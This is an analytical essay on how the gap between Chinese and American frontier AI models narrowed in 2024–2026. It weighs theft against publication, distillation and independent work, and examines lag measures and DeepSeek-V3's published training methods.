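# The narrowing gap between Chinese and American AI models in 2024 and 2025 as evidence on how leads erode without theft

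## The claim that security decides how long an AI lead lasts

American companies have built most of the world's frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. Chinese developers came within months of matching them in 2024 and 2025. The best-known case is DeepSeek, which released the language models V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Both were competitive with the leading American models on several standard tests, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). Nobody has publicly shown that DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer stole an American model to narrow the gap.

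The narrowing gap is awkward for a view with a good deal of support in American AI policy, that a lead in AI lasts about as long as the leader can prevent theft. Perhaps a rival can come close without stealing much, in which case security affects the length of a lead less than supporters of this view think. Perhaps Chinese developers did steal something and the theft has stayed hidden. Or perhaps they had help that was neither theft nor independent work.

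The two Chinese developers that matter most here are DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, and the Qwen team at Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud-computing group. Both have a commercial reason to present their progress as their own work, and the American companies that accuse Chinese rivals of copying would gain commercially from restrictions on those rivals.

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large file of numbers. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. DeepSeek and Alibaba release many of their models as open-weight models, meaning anyone can download the weights. The leading American companies mostly keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Producing the weights takes training compute (the arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in training) and algorithmic insight (knowledge of how to train or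 run models better). An insight that its owner has not published is an algorithmic secret.

Leads can be measured in time or in test scores. The lag is the number of months the follower takes to reach a level of capability after the leader first reaches it. The score gap is the difference between their best scores on the same test at the same date. It can shrink while the lag stays the same, for instance when the leader has nearly reached the top of the scale. The argument about security is about lead duration, which is how long the leader stays ahead before a rival matches it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a modelling paper on agreements to restrain AI, describes this in practical terms as the number of months the leader could stop work altogether and still be ahead.

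Theft means taking weights, code or unpublished documents without permission. It does not include distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Developers often distil their own models. Distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use is unauthorised distillation, which American companies tend to describe in the language of theft. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, his testimony to a US government commission on China, Lohn (2026) called it uncertain whether American law on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibits the practice.

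### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for security in June 2024 in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness. He argues that American laboratories must protect two assets, model weights and algorithmic secrets, and gives a different timetable for each.

A finished model's weights are stored in a file, so a thief who copies it gets the result of all the work that went into making the model. Aschenbrenner worries most about the theft of a model that can itself do AI research, because China could then use it to develop the next model and wipe out the American lead. But he places that danger some years away, and he grants that stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would not help China much without the recipe behind it.

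He argued that secrets matter sooner, because better methods contribute about as much to AI progress as more compute does. He estimated that they reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. Until a couple of years before he wrote, the laboratories had published nearly everything, which he thought explained why so many companies had decent models. The leading laboratories had since stopped. He also expected that making existing models bigger would soon fail because training data would run out. He thought the solution to this "data wall" would be new methods then under development in a few American laboratories, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and synthetic data. He therefore predicted far more divergence between laboratories, between countries, and between private and open models.

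Aschenbrenner expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default. If they could defend their secrets, he thought, the advantage could easily be worth 10 to 100 times more compute. At his rate of half an order of magnitude a year, a tenfold advantage equals two years of progress in methods, and a hundredfold advantage equals four. By comparison, he thought export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, raised the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold.

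He expected the laboratories' secrets to leak. Thousands of people had access to the most important ones, with almost no background checks, and the laboratories stored material on services that were easy to hack. He predicted that key breakthroughs towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) would reach the Chinese government within 12 to 24 months, that is, by the middle of 2026. Failing to protect secrets was "probably the most likely way in which China is able to stay competitive". In a later chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that China's path was to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". He thought Chinese models at the time were at best level with those of second-tier American laboratories, and that some were little more than reworked American open releases.

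Two of Aschenbrenner's supporting arguments are in tension. One is that secrecy is feasible. He thinks only dozens of people need the implementation details of a given breakthrough, even if many more know the general idea, and trading firms keep secrets that an employee could pass on in an hour's conversation. The other answers the objection that stolen methods would be useless without the tacit knowledge of the people who developed them. He replies that Chinese teams already know how to carry out large training runs but lack the recipe, which someone could convey in a one-hour call.

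That reply supports his case for locking down the laboratories, but a team skilled enough to turn an hour's conversation into a frontier model may also be able to work out a good part of the recipe on its own. Aschenbrenner says little about how long that would take. He assumes it would take too long to matter when he claims that China would be stuck at the data wall if denied the American breakthroughs.

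### The RAND version

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues restated the concern in July 2026, with more care and fewer predictions. They drew on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts, most of them from security. They point out that a thief who steals a model's weights needs only hardware to have a working model at once. A thief who steals an insight still has to train a model, but the insight can improve every model the thief trains from then on, if the thief has the compute, data and engineers to use it. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. An adversary who had obtained it before publication could have made each later generation of its models more useful.

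Insights are also harder to guard because they sit in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and some can be explained in a few sentences. The RAND team lists 44 ways an adversary might get at them, and its experts worried most about employees who talk too freely, recruits planted by a foreign service, and staff who leave.

None of this establishes how much longer a lead would last if the laboratories took the advice. The paper says that theft could compress years of progress but declines to estimate the effect of stealing any particular insight. Although it cites DeepSeek when arguing that insight theft can let a country overcome a shortage of resources, it describes DeepSeek's use of algorithmic innovation, including distillation, and does not allege a theft. The example supports the idea that good methods can make up for scarce compute, without showing where those methods came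 from.

Two properties in the RAND framework bear directly on how long a lead lasts. Observability is whether outsiders can detect an insight from a product's behaviour. Some training tricks leave no trace. An example in the framework of an insight that outsiders easily notice and reverse-engineer is the concept of a reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. Shelf life covers, among other things, how long it takes somebody else to find the same insight, which can be weeks or years according to the framework. Even a perfectly kept secret therefore extends a lead only until rivals discover it or find something that works as well.

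### How a follower catches up

Theft is one of many ways AI can spread. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of case studies from the research group Rethink Priorities, also lists open publication, replication and leaks. It is useful to distinguish nine channels through which a developer could catch up with a foreign leader.

| Channel | What the follower gets | Can the leader's security close it? |
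|---|---|---|
| Its own discoveries | Methods its own staff work out | No |
| Published papers | Methods, often with full details | No, though the leader can stop publishing |
| Open weights | A finished model to run, study and build on | No, though the leader can stop releasing |
| Hiring | Know-how in people's heads | Partly, by vetting staff and limiting what each one knows |
| Knowing that a thing is possible | A target worth spending money on | Only by hiding the product itself |
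| More chips | Training compute | No, this is a matter for export controls |
| Distillation | Examples of a stronger model's behaviour | Partly, by checking customers and limiting outputs |
| Stolen secrets | Unpublished methods | Yes, in principle |
| Stolen weights | The finished model | Yes, in principle |

Security in the ordinary sense fully covers only the last two rows. A leader who stops publishing closes two more routes from then on, but cannot take back what is already public, and other people will keep publishing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that developers released 65.7% of new foundation models (large general-purpose models) openly in 2023, up from 44.4% in 2022, and that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their first degree in China. Neither figure isolates the frontier, where secrecy is greatest, but both suggest that a lot of knowledge spreads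 in ways a laboratory's security would not detect.

In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) starts from the observation that a capability usually gets cheaper to copy after its first demonstration, because chips and methods improve and more people learn how it works. Controls can therefore become less effective even if nobody relaxes them. In his framework, measures such as export controls delay copying for a limited time.

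OpenAI's GPT-3 lost its lead without theft before the Chinese models drew close. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. Rethink Priorities found that DeepMind had a better model seven months later, and that the first equally good open-weight model, from Meta, came after 23 months. Both companies trained their own models. We can learn little about well-kept secrets from this case, because OpenAI had publicly described GPT-3's method, but it gives an idea of how quickly competent rivals can close a gap without theft.

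*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of open-weight models, suggests for future work a model in which leakage, theft, independent development and foreign release each have their own chance of ending the wait. A simple version shows how much perfect security would add to a lead. Let *s* be the chance per month that theft ends the lead and *o* the chance per month that anything else does, both small and constant. The average lead is then 1/(*s* + *o*) months, or 1/*o* months if theft is ruled out, so perfect security multiplies the average lead by 1 + *s*/*o*.

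Suppose a rival would take 24 months on average to catch up through theft alone and six months through all other means. The lead would last 4.8 months on average, and perfect security would extend it to six. If theft would instead take six months and all other means 48, the lead would last a little over five months, and perfect security would extend it to 48. Security barely matters in the first case and is decisive in the second, but an observer who knew only that the lead lasted about five months could not tell which case applied.

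The formula suits stolen weights better than stolen methods. Weights arrive all at once, whereas methods speed up work already under way, so *Agreements Have a Clock* gives the follower's progress two terms, one for its own research and one for knowledge that spreads from the leader. In both set-ups, though, the deciding factor is how fast the follower would progress without theft. The Chinese record of 2024 and 2025 is useful mainly as evidence of that speed.

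### Three versions of the claim

The claim that security determines how long a lead lasts may mean different things, and the record is more relevant to some of them than to others.

Some people who make this claim mean the security of model weights. Covino and Delaney come close to this in *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*. They credit American investment and chip controls with much of the advantage, but say that it depends on guarding breakthroughs from theft and sabotage. They think the main danger is the theft of models that companies use internally and have not released. Taken strictly, the weights version predicts that in 2024 and 2025 a rival without American weights would stay well behind, and that any rival that came close would have stolen weights. An American company can at least partly check this by downloading the weights that DeepSeek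 or Alibaba has published and comparing them with its own.

However, these years are a weak test of this claim, because they show little about what happens once a model is valuable enough to be worth a serious operation to steal it. Aschenbrenner himself thought weights were not yet worth much, and Lohn says that until recently China had only limited motives to steal AI.

Aschenbrenner's position is that, in the near term, secrecy of methods decides how long a lead lasts. A narrow gap, taken alone, fits his forecast, because he predicted years of advantage if the laboratories kept their secrets and Chinese parity if they leaked, and he thought they were leaking already. Testing his account against its rivals therefore depends on where the Chinese laboratories got their methods. If DeepSeek and Qwen relied on unpublished American techniques, with no public trail and no sign of the experiments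 needed to find them, he was right about the mechanism. He was wrong about it if they used published papers and their own work, since secrecy would not have been what held them back. R1 is the most telling case because DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, one of the methods that Aschenbrenner expected to carry American laboratories past the data wall and out of reach.

The broadest version of the claim is that a lead depends on controlling all access, including access to a model's outputs. Anthropic, an American company that sells closed models in competition with Chinese ones, comes closest to stating this version in *2028* (2026). It grants that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent, but says they have stayed close by getting around chip controls and distilling American models on a large scale, and that closing both routes might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. This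 implies that Chinese progress in 2024 and 2025 depended on American chips and model outputs. The gains should therefore be largest in skills that a model's answers reveal, and the lag should grow when the supply of either chips or outputs shrinks.

Model outputs are an odd thing to secure, since they are what the company sells. Anthropic's version of the claim also combines limits on access to outputs with limits on access to chips. If the lag widened after a crackdown on both, that alone would not show which restriction had caused it.

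## How far Chinese models trailed American ones, 2023 to 2026

In July 2026, well-informed people disagreed about whether the best Chinese model was a few weeks or about six months behind the American frontier. They had access to much the same test results, and a good part of the disagreement came from what they chose to measure.

### Score gap and lag

The most useful data come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, has 130 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

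The blogger scaling01 (2026) explains the statistics behind the index in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Each model has a capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope *a*, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. In the usual form of this method, the expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

That curve flattens near the top, which is one reason the score gap on a benchmark can shrink while the lag stays the same. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.2, a leader at 137 ECI points scores 80% and a follower at 130 scores 50%. After both gain 14 points, they score about 98% and 94%. The score gap has fallen from 30 percentage points to four, but the follower is still seven ECI points behind.

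The ECI has no ceiling, so it avoids this problem, but the lag still depends on the leader's speed, since it is roughly the score gap divided by the leader's rate of progress. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with six points a year for non-reasoning models. A gap of seven points is 14 months of progress at the slower rate and six months at the faster one. If the leader speeds up, a follower's lag in months can shrink even as the gap in points grows.

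Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Chinese models began to close in at about the same time, so comparing score gaps from before and after that spring is a poor way to judge how the lag changed.

### Epoch's seven months

By Epoch AI's measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and calculates how long it has been since the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The scores run to December 2025.

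The 14-month lag runs from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to 7 May 2024, when DeepSeek-V2 became the first Chinese model to match it on the index. Epoch says V2 surpassed GPT-4, but V2 has 125.5 points and GPT-4 has 125.8, so V2 counts as a match only because of the one-point tolerance.

A later case shows how the lag changes from day to day. On 25 July 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a reasoning model that scored 145.3. The first American model to beat that by more than a point was OpenAI's o3, which scored 146.8 and came out on 16 April. Until then the best American model had been no better than Alibaba's new one, so the lag in July was 100 days, or about 3.3 months. It then grew by a day every day because no meaningfully better Chinese model appeared; Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, in September, raised the best Chinese score by only 0.02 points. By 1 December the lag had reached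 7.5 months, more than double the July figure.

The July figure is also lower than Epoch's stated minimum of four months. Epoch doesn't explain the difference, but it probably comes from which American release the count starts from. The top American score jumped past Qwen's in April 2025. The last leading American model that Qwen had matched was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.0 and came out on 25 March. Counting from that date gives 4.0 months, the stated minimum.

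Both counts are defensible. scaling01 prefers to compare fitted trend lines but also reports the two counts as an interval, since one tends to underestimate the lag and the other to overestimate it. The table gives both counts, calculated from the scores and release dates in Epoch's data.

| Date | Best Chinese model | Best American model | Score gap | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 (125.5) | GPT-4 Turbo (127.2) | 1.7 | 2.2 to 13.8 |
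| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (139.3) | o1 (142.3) | 3.0 | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (145.3) | o3-pro (148.8) | 3.5 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| 1 December 2025 | Qwen3-Max (145.3) | Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | 8.7 | 7.5 to 8.2 |

The score gap grows with each row, while the longer estimate of the lag falls from almost 14 months to four and then doubles. In the first row, a long lag coincides with a small score gap because the American frontier had hardly moved in the year after GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 was less than two points behind the best American model, even though the model it had just matched was more than a year old.

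The table omits DeepSeek-V3 because Epoch AI gives a single score to both the original December 2024 version and a March 2025 update. An earlier edition of the index listed them separately, at 132.3 and 136.2.

These lags are all less precise than their decimals suggest. Epoch's uncertainty range runs from 141.9 to 148.4 for the Qwen model and from 144.5 to 148.8 for o3. If Qwen had scored half a point higher, it would have counted as equal to o3, and Epoch's rule as written would have put the lag in July at about 1.5 months.

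### Chat ratings and government tests

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* shows the gap narrowing more sharply. It uses ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 103 rating points in January 2024 and by 23 in February 2025.

The ratings work much like chess ratings, so a lead in points translates into an expected share of wins. Voters should prefer the American model about 64% of the time when it leads by 103 points, and about 53% of the time when it leads by 23. But this score gap is based on ordinary conversation, and two models that seem equally good to most visitors can still differ a great deal on hard mathematics or long programming tasks.

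Tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put Chinese models further back. CAISI has a stake in the results, since its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes it as part of an effort to secure American leadership in AI. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models, including V3.1, behind the best American ones. That November, CAISI (2025) judged Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, to be the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American models.

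In the spring of 2026, CAISI gave its first widely quoted estimate, in months, of the gap, putting DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). According to Digital Today (2026), the test covered nine benchmarks in five areas, and V4 performed at roughly the level of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025.

An eight-month lag is compatible with Epoch AI's shorter figures. In an updated edition of the index, Epoch gives 151.6 points to Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in the same month as V4. That score is slightly higher than GPT-5's, and GPT-5 had been out for 8.4 months. The first American model to beat K2.6 by more than a point was Gemini 3 Pro, which had been out for 5.0 months, so an analyst could honestly report a lag of either 8.4 or 5.0 months.

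The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open-weight models lag closed ones in cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In its first public analysis of the subject, quoted by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

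AISI's comparison used 70 tests of narrow cyber skills. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The gap was somewhat longer on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a long, multi-step attack.

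### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that K3 had caught up with models that had been America's best only weeks earlier, and at a much lower price. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that K3 had overturned the usual estimate that Chinese models trailed by six to eight months. The headline of Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

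K3 placed first in a ranking of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites), with 1,679 points against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It came third, behind those two models, on a popular index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. scaling01 calculated that K3 fell on that index between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old, a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months.

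The same blogger then used the results available at the time to estimate K3's ECI at 155.5, with a range of 153.9 to 158.2. This placed K3 between OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Changing the index more than tripled the estimated lag, even though the model and the method of counting stayed the same.

Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was strong at both. The ECI includes very hard mathematics, where K3 was weak. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* puts K3's score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, at about 39%, while some American models scored close to 90%. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models in security work.

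Moonshot's own list of results left out most of these weak points. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks listed, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, none tested cyber skills, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics among them. Moonshot had a reason to choose flattering tests, since it would soon tell investors about plans to list its shares in Hong Kong.

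Tuning for benchmarks may also have raised scores. If a benchmark is public and a computer can check the answers, a developer can train its model on very similar tasks, and the score then overstates how good the model is at anything else. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI blogger Zvi thought K3 probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use. He also noted that its published scores came from running it at maximum effort, typically with much more text per answer than Fable or Sol used in similar tests. He put K3 at least four months behind, with a median guess of six.

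American companies can also tune their models to public tests, so tuning distorts the gap only if Chinese developers do more of it. A company trying to attract attention with a cheaper product might plausibly do so, but the evidence here is mostly the judgement of people who had used K3 for a few days. The mathematics and cyber results are stronger evidence. They suggest that "a few weeks" was a fair estimate of K3's lag in front-end coding but not of its lag overall.

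OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile building newer systems, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, which Axios said could restore some of the American lead.

### Open-weight and unreleased models

Epoch AI also estimates how far open-weight models from any country trail the best closed ones, and these figures are easy to mistake for estimates of the Chinese lag. It at one point put the average open-weight lag at three months and about seven points, and it gives four months and eight points for the period since January 2026. In July 2024, for example, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was about two points ahead of DeepSeek-V2, so the open-weight lag at that time depended on an American model and was weak evidence of how far China trailed.

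The seven-month average lag is longer than the four-month estimate largely because it includes the long wait for a Chinese model as good as GPT-4. Nationality no longer explains much of the difference, since the leading open-weight models were Chinese by 2026, but the counting method probably does. At the frontier's recent pace, eight points are about seven months of progress. Epoch compares them to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI eight and a half months to cover. A count that starts with the first closed model to pull clearly ahead tends to give a shorter lag, because that model may have jumped well past the follower's level.

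Every figure so far depends on release dates, but companies have their best models before the public does. Anthropic's staff could use its model Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before a limited launch on 7 April. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it in April 2025. The lag of Alibaba's July 2025 Qwen model would be 7.1 months instead of 3.3 if measured from the announcement, although the version OpenAI showed in December may have differed from the one it released.

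Chinese companies also hold back finished models, so the lag counting unreleased models exceeds the lag in public releases only by the extra time American companies wait. scaling01 thinks American companies do wait longer, because they test more thoroughly for safety, and suggests this could add about a month to the lag. Outsiders have little way to check this, which matters for the argument about theft because Covino and Delaney worry mainly about unreleased models.

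Epoch's backward-looking lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level, but the length of a lead depends on how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Unreleased models can affect these two measures differently. Mythos Preview does not change K3's backward-looking lag, because K3 is far below its level. But scaling01 estimates that Mythos scores about 161 on the ECI, which the trend line for Chinese models reaches in March 2027, 11 months after the launch (range 8.7 to 14.4 months). That is about twice K3's backward-looking lag, though it is a forecast that assumes Chinese progress continues at its recent pace.

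### When the gap narrowed

The lag on the ECI fell sharply between May 2024 and January 2025. The day before DeepSeek-V2 came out in May, the highest-scoring Chinese model was Yi-34B, from the start-up 01.AI. It scored eight and a half points below GPT-4, which was then almost 14 months old. When DeepSeek released R1 in January, the lag was between one month and a little over four.

The fall was probably less sudden than that, because some Chinese models from early 2024, such as Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, have no score on the index and may already have been closer to GPT-4 than Yi-34B was. But the chat ratings support the rough timing, since most of the American lead in those ratings disappeared between January 2024 and February 2025.

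The later trend depends on the measure. On the ECI, the lag has gone up and down without a clear trend. It was about four months in July 2025 and about eight that December. The first Chinese model to score above o3 was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release. K2.6 cut the lag to between five and eight months in April. The unofficial estimate of the lag for K3 is lower still, but Zvi notes that K3 lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so it was about as good as expected from earlier Chinese models.

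AISI's cyber tests do show the gap narrowing further, from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. The Artificial Analysis index also shows it narrowing, with the leading Chinese labs improving faster than the American ones since autumn 2025. scaling01 calculates that the Chinese labs would overtake the American ones on that index in late 2027 if present trends continue. However, scaling01 does not trust the index as a measure of general ability and finds no such crossover on the ECI.

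The ECI score gap has not narrowed since DeepSeek-V2. It was 1.7 points in May 2024 and 8.7 in December 2025, and K3's estimated score was still about 4.5 points below Fable 5's. Chinese developers have kept pace even though the frontier has advanced much faster than it did in 2023.

The large, well-supported change therefore came in 2024, when the lag shrank from more than a year to a few months. An account of how the American lead eroded has to explain that period above all, when DeepSeek built V3 and R1.

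## How DeepSeek-V3 was built and where its methods came from

DeepSeek released V3's weights in December 2024 with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024), a long account of how it built the model. The company cites earlier work for most of its methods, so outsiders can check whether each one can be traced to public sources.

V3 is a transformer, the type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next token. Each of its 61 layers has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. DeepSeek changed both parts to make the model cheaper to train and run.

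### Mixture of experts

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, to process each token, whereas a conventional "dense" model uses all of its parameters. In 58 of V3's 61 layers, DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward network with 257 smaller networks called experts. One of these, the shared expert, processes every token. A component called the router scores the other 256 for each token, and only the eight with the highest scores process it. The layer then adds up the outputs, weighting those of the eight chosen experts by their scores.

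This design, called a mixture of experts, was well known. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google used it in language models in 2017, and Google researchers scaled it up with GShard in 2020 and Switch Transformers in 2021. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's work, a typical model of this kind had 8 or 16 experts in a layer by the time DeepSeek adopted the design, and sent each token to one or two of them.

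In *DeepSeekMoE* (January 2024), DeepSeek's researchers split each expert into several smaller ones and activated proportionally more of them. If two of 16 experts process each token, there are 120 possible pairs. Splitting each expert into four and using eight of the pieces per token keeps the amount of computation the same but allows about 4.4 billion combinations. The paper also introduced the shared expert, which is meant to hold common knowledge so that the others don't all have to learn it.

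The router in a mixture of experts can favour a few experts. Because the experts are on different chips, some chips then have too much work while others are idle, and the rarely chosen experts learn little. The usual remedy, which the Google papers also used, is an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use that developers add to the training objective. If the penalty is too strong, it makes the model worse at predicting text.

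V3 mostly does without the penalty. Each expert *i* has a score *s*ᵢ for a given token and a bias *b*ᵢ. The router picks the eight experts with the highest *s*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ but weights their outputs by *s*ᵢ alone. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underused one by the same amount. DeepSeek presents this as one of V3's main innovations, although *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) described it four months earlier. V3 keeps a very weak auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single text.

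To test the method, DeepSeek trained a 229-billion-parameter model twice on 578 billion tokens, once with the old method and once with the new one. The new version solved 46.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, against 40.2% for the old one. It did slightly worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, scoring 67.2% against 68.3%. DeepSeek also found, in smaller models, that an auxiliary loss worked as well as the bias if it applied to a whole batch of texts instead of to each text. A laboratory that had discovered the bias method and kept it secret would therefore probably not have gained much time, because others could have got the same benefit another way.

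### Attention with less memory

When a model generates text, its attention layers use two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token. The software keeps these in memory to avoid recomputing them. V3 has 128 attention heads in each layer, and each head's key and value contain 128 numbers apiece, so standard attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token per layer.

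Multi-head latent attention (MLA) instead stores a compressed list of 512 numbers, from which the model reconstructs the keys and values for all the heads, plus 64 numbers that record the token's position. The total of 576 is less than 2% of what standard attention would store. For a text of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, this cuts the memory needed from about 512 gigabytes to 9.

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in May 2024 and reported that V2's key-value cache was 93.3% smaller than that of its previous large model. MLA's practical advantage over rivals was smaller than its advantage over standard attention, because few developers still used standard attention for large models in 2024.

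Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that multi-head latent attention (MLA) took DeepSeek several months to develop and drew the attention of many leading American laboratories. They expected Western laboratories to copy DeepSeek's published improvements almost immediately.

### Predicting two tokens at once

During training, V3 predicts the next token and, through an extra module, the one after that, which gives it more to learn from each stretch of text. DeepSeek says the idea came from a paper by Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta, published earlier in 2024. The Meta team's model predicted several future tokens independently. DeepSeek's model made its predictions in sequence, much as another published method, EAGLE, had done to speed up text generation.

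In a test on a 229-billion-parameter model, training the model to predict one extra token raised its HumanEval score from 44.5% to 53.7%, while its MMLU score fell from 67.5% to 66.6%. Users can discard the extra module after training or use it to speed up text generation. It predicts the second token correctly 85 to 90% of the time, which makes V3 about 1.8 times as fast.

Meta published an idea, and within the same year DeepSeek had adapted it, tested it at scale and put it into a model close to the frontier. Better security at Meta would not have prevented this, because the idea was already public.

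### Eight-bit training

Developers usually train models with numbers stored in 16 or 32 bits. A chip can in theory multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones and store them in less memory, but 8-bit numbers cover only a small range of values. If a group of numbers shares one scale, a single very large value can raise the scale so far that the small ones round to zero.

DeepSeek's engineers limited the errors from 8-bit training by giving each small group of numbers its own scaling factor. A group was 128 numbers for the data flowing through the model and a block of 128 by 128 for the weights. They also found that their Nvidia H800 chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up products of 8-bit numbers, which caused errors of almost 2% in one test. Their software therefore moves the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. The most sensitive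 components, including attention and the router, stay at higher precision. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the model's prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit training.

Researchers had published on 8-bit training for years before DeepSeek-V3, and in September 2024 Fishman and colleagues described using it at the scale of a trillion tokens. DeepSeek claims only to be the first to show that it works for an extremely large model. Patel and colleagues object that leading American laboratories had been training in 8 bits for some time. Both claims may be true, because those laboratories had not published their work.

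If Patel and colleagues are right, 8-bit training at this scale was an American algorithmic secret, and DeepSeek managed to do it anyway. The company cites the public papers it started from, reports its comparison runs and describes a workaround for a flaw in the chips it used, which suggests it did the engineering itself. It could still have learned from a leak that the method worked.

### Working around slow connections

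Nvidia designed the H800 for China to comply with export controls. It computes as fast as the H100, the version sold elsewhere, but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. This especially hinders a mixture-of-experts model, because the experts that process a token are usually on other chips. DeepSeek found that communication would take about as long as computation, so without a remedy the chips would have been idle roughly half the time.

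DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which lets chips compute on one batch of text while data for another is in transit. DualPipe splits the backward pass, the stage of training that works out how to adjust the weights, in the same way as Zero Bubble, a 2023 method. It also feeds batches into the chain of chips from both ends. DeepSeek compares DualPipe with Chimera, a 2021 method. The engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers and reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

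Copying does not easily explain how DeepSeek worked around slow connections between chips, because American laboratories could buy chips with faster connections and had less reason to solve that problem. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company writes that it fitted each design decision to the limits of its hardware. This description is flattering, but the detailed engineering in the technical report supports it.

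### Where each method came from

| Component | Published earlier by others | Published earlier by DeepSeek | New in V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Basic design, 2017 to 2021 | Small experts and a shared expert, January 2024 | Larger scale and a changed scoring rule |
| Load balancing | Auxiliary loss | Bias method, August 2024 | Use in a very large model |
| MLA | Standard attention, 2017 | The whole method, May 2024 | Little |
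| Two-token prediction | Meta's method and EAGLE, 2024 | Nothing | The sequential version and tests at scale |
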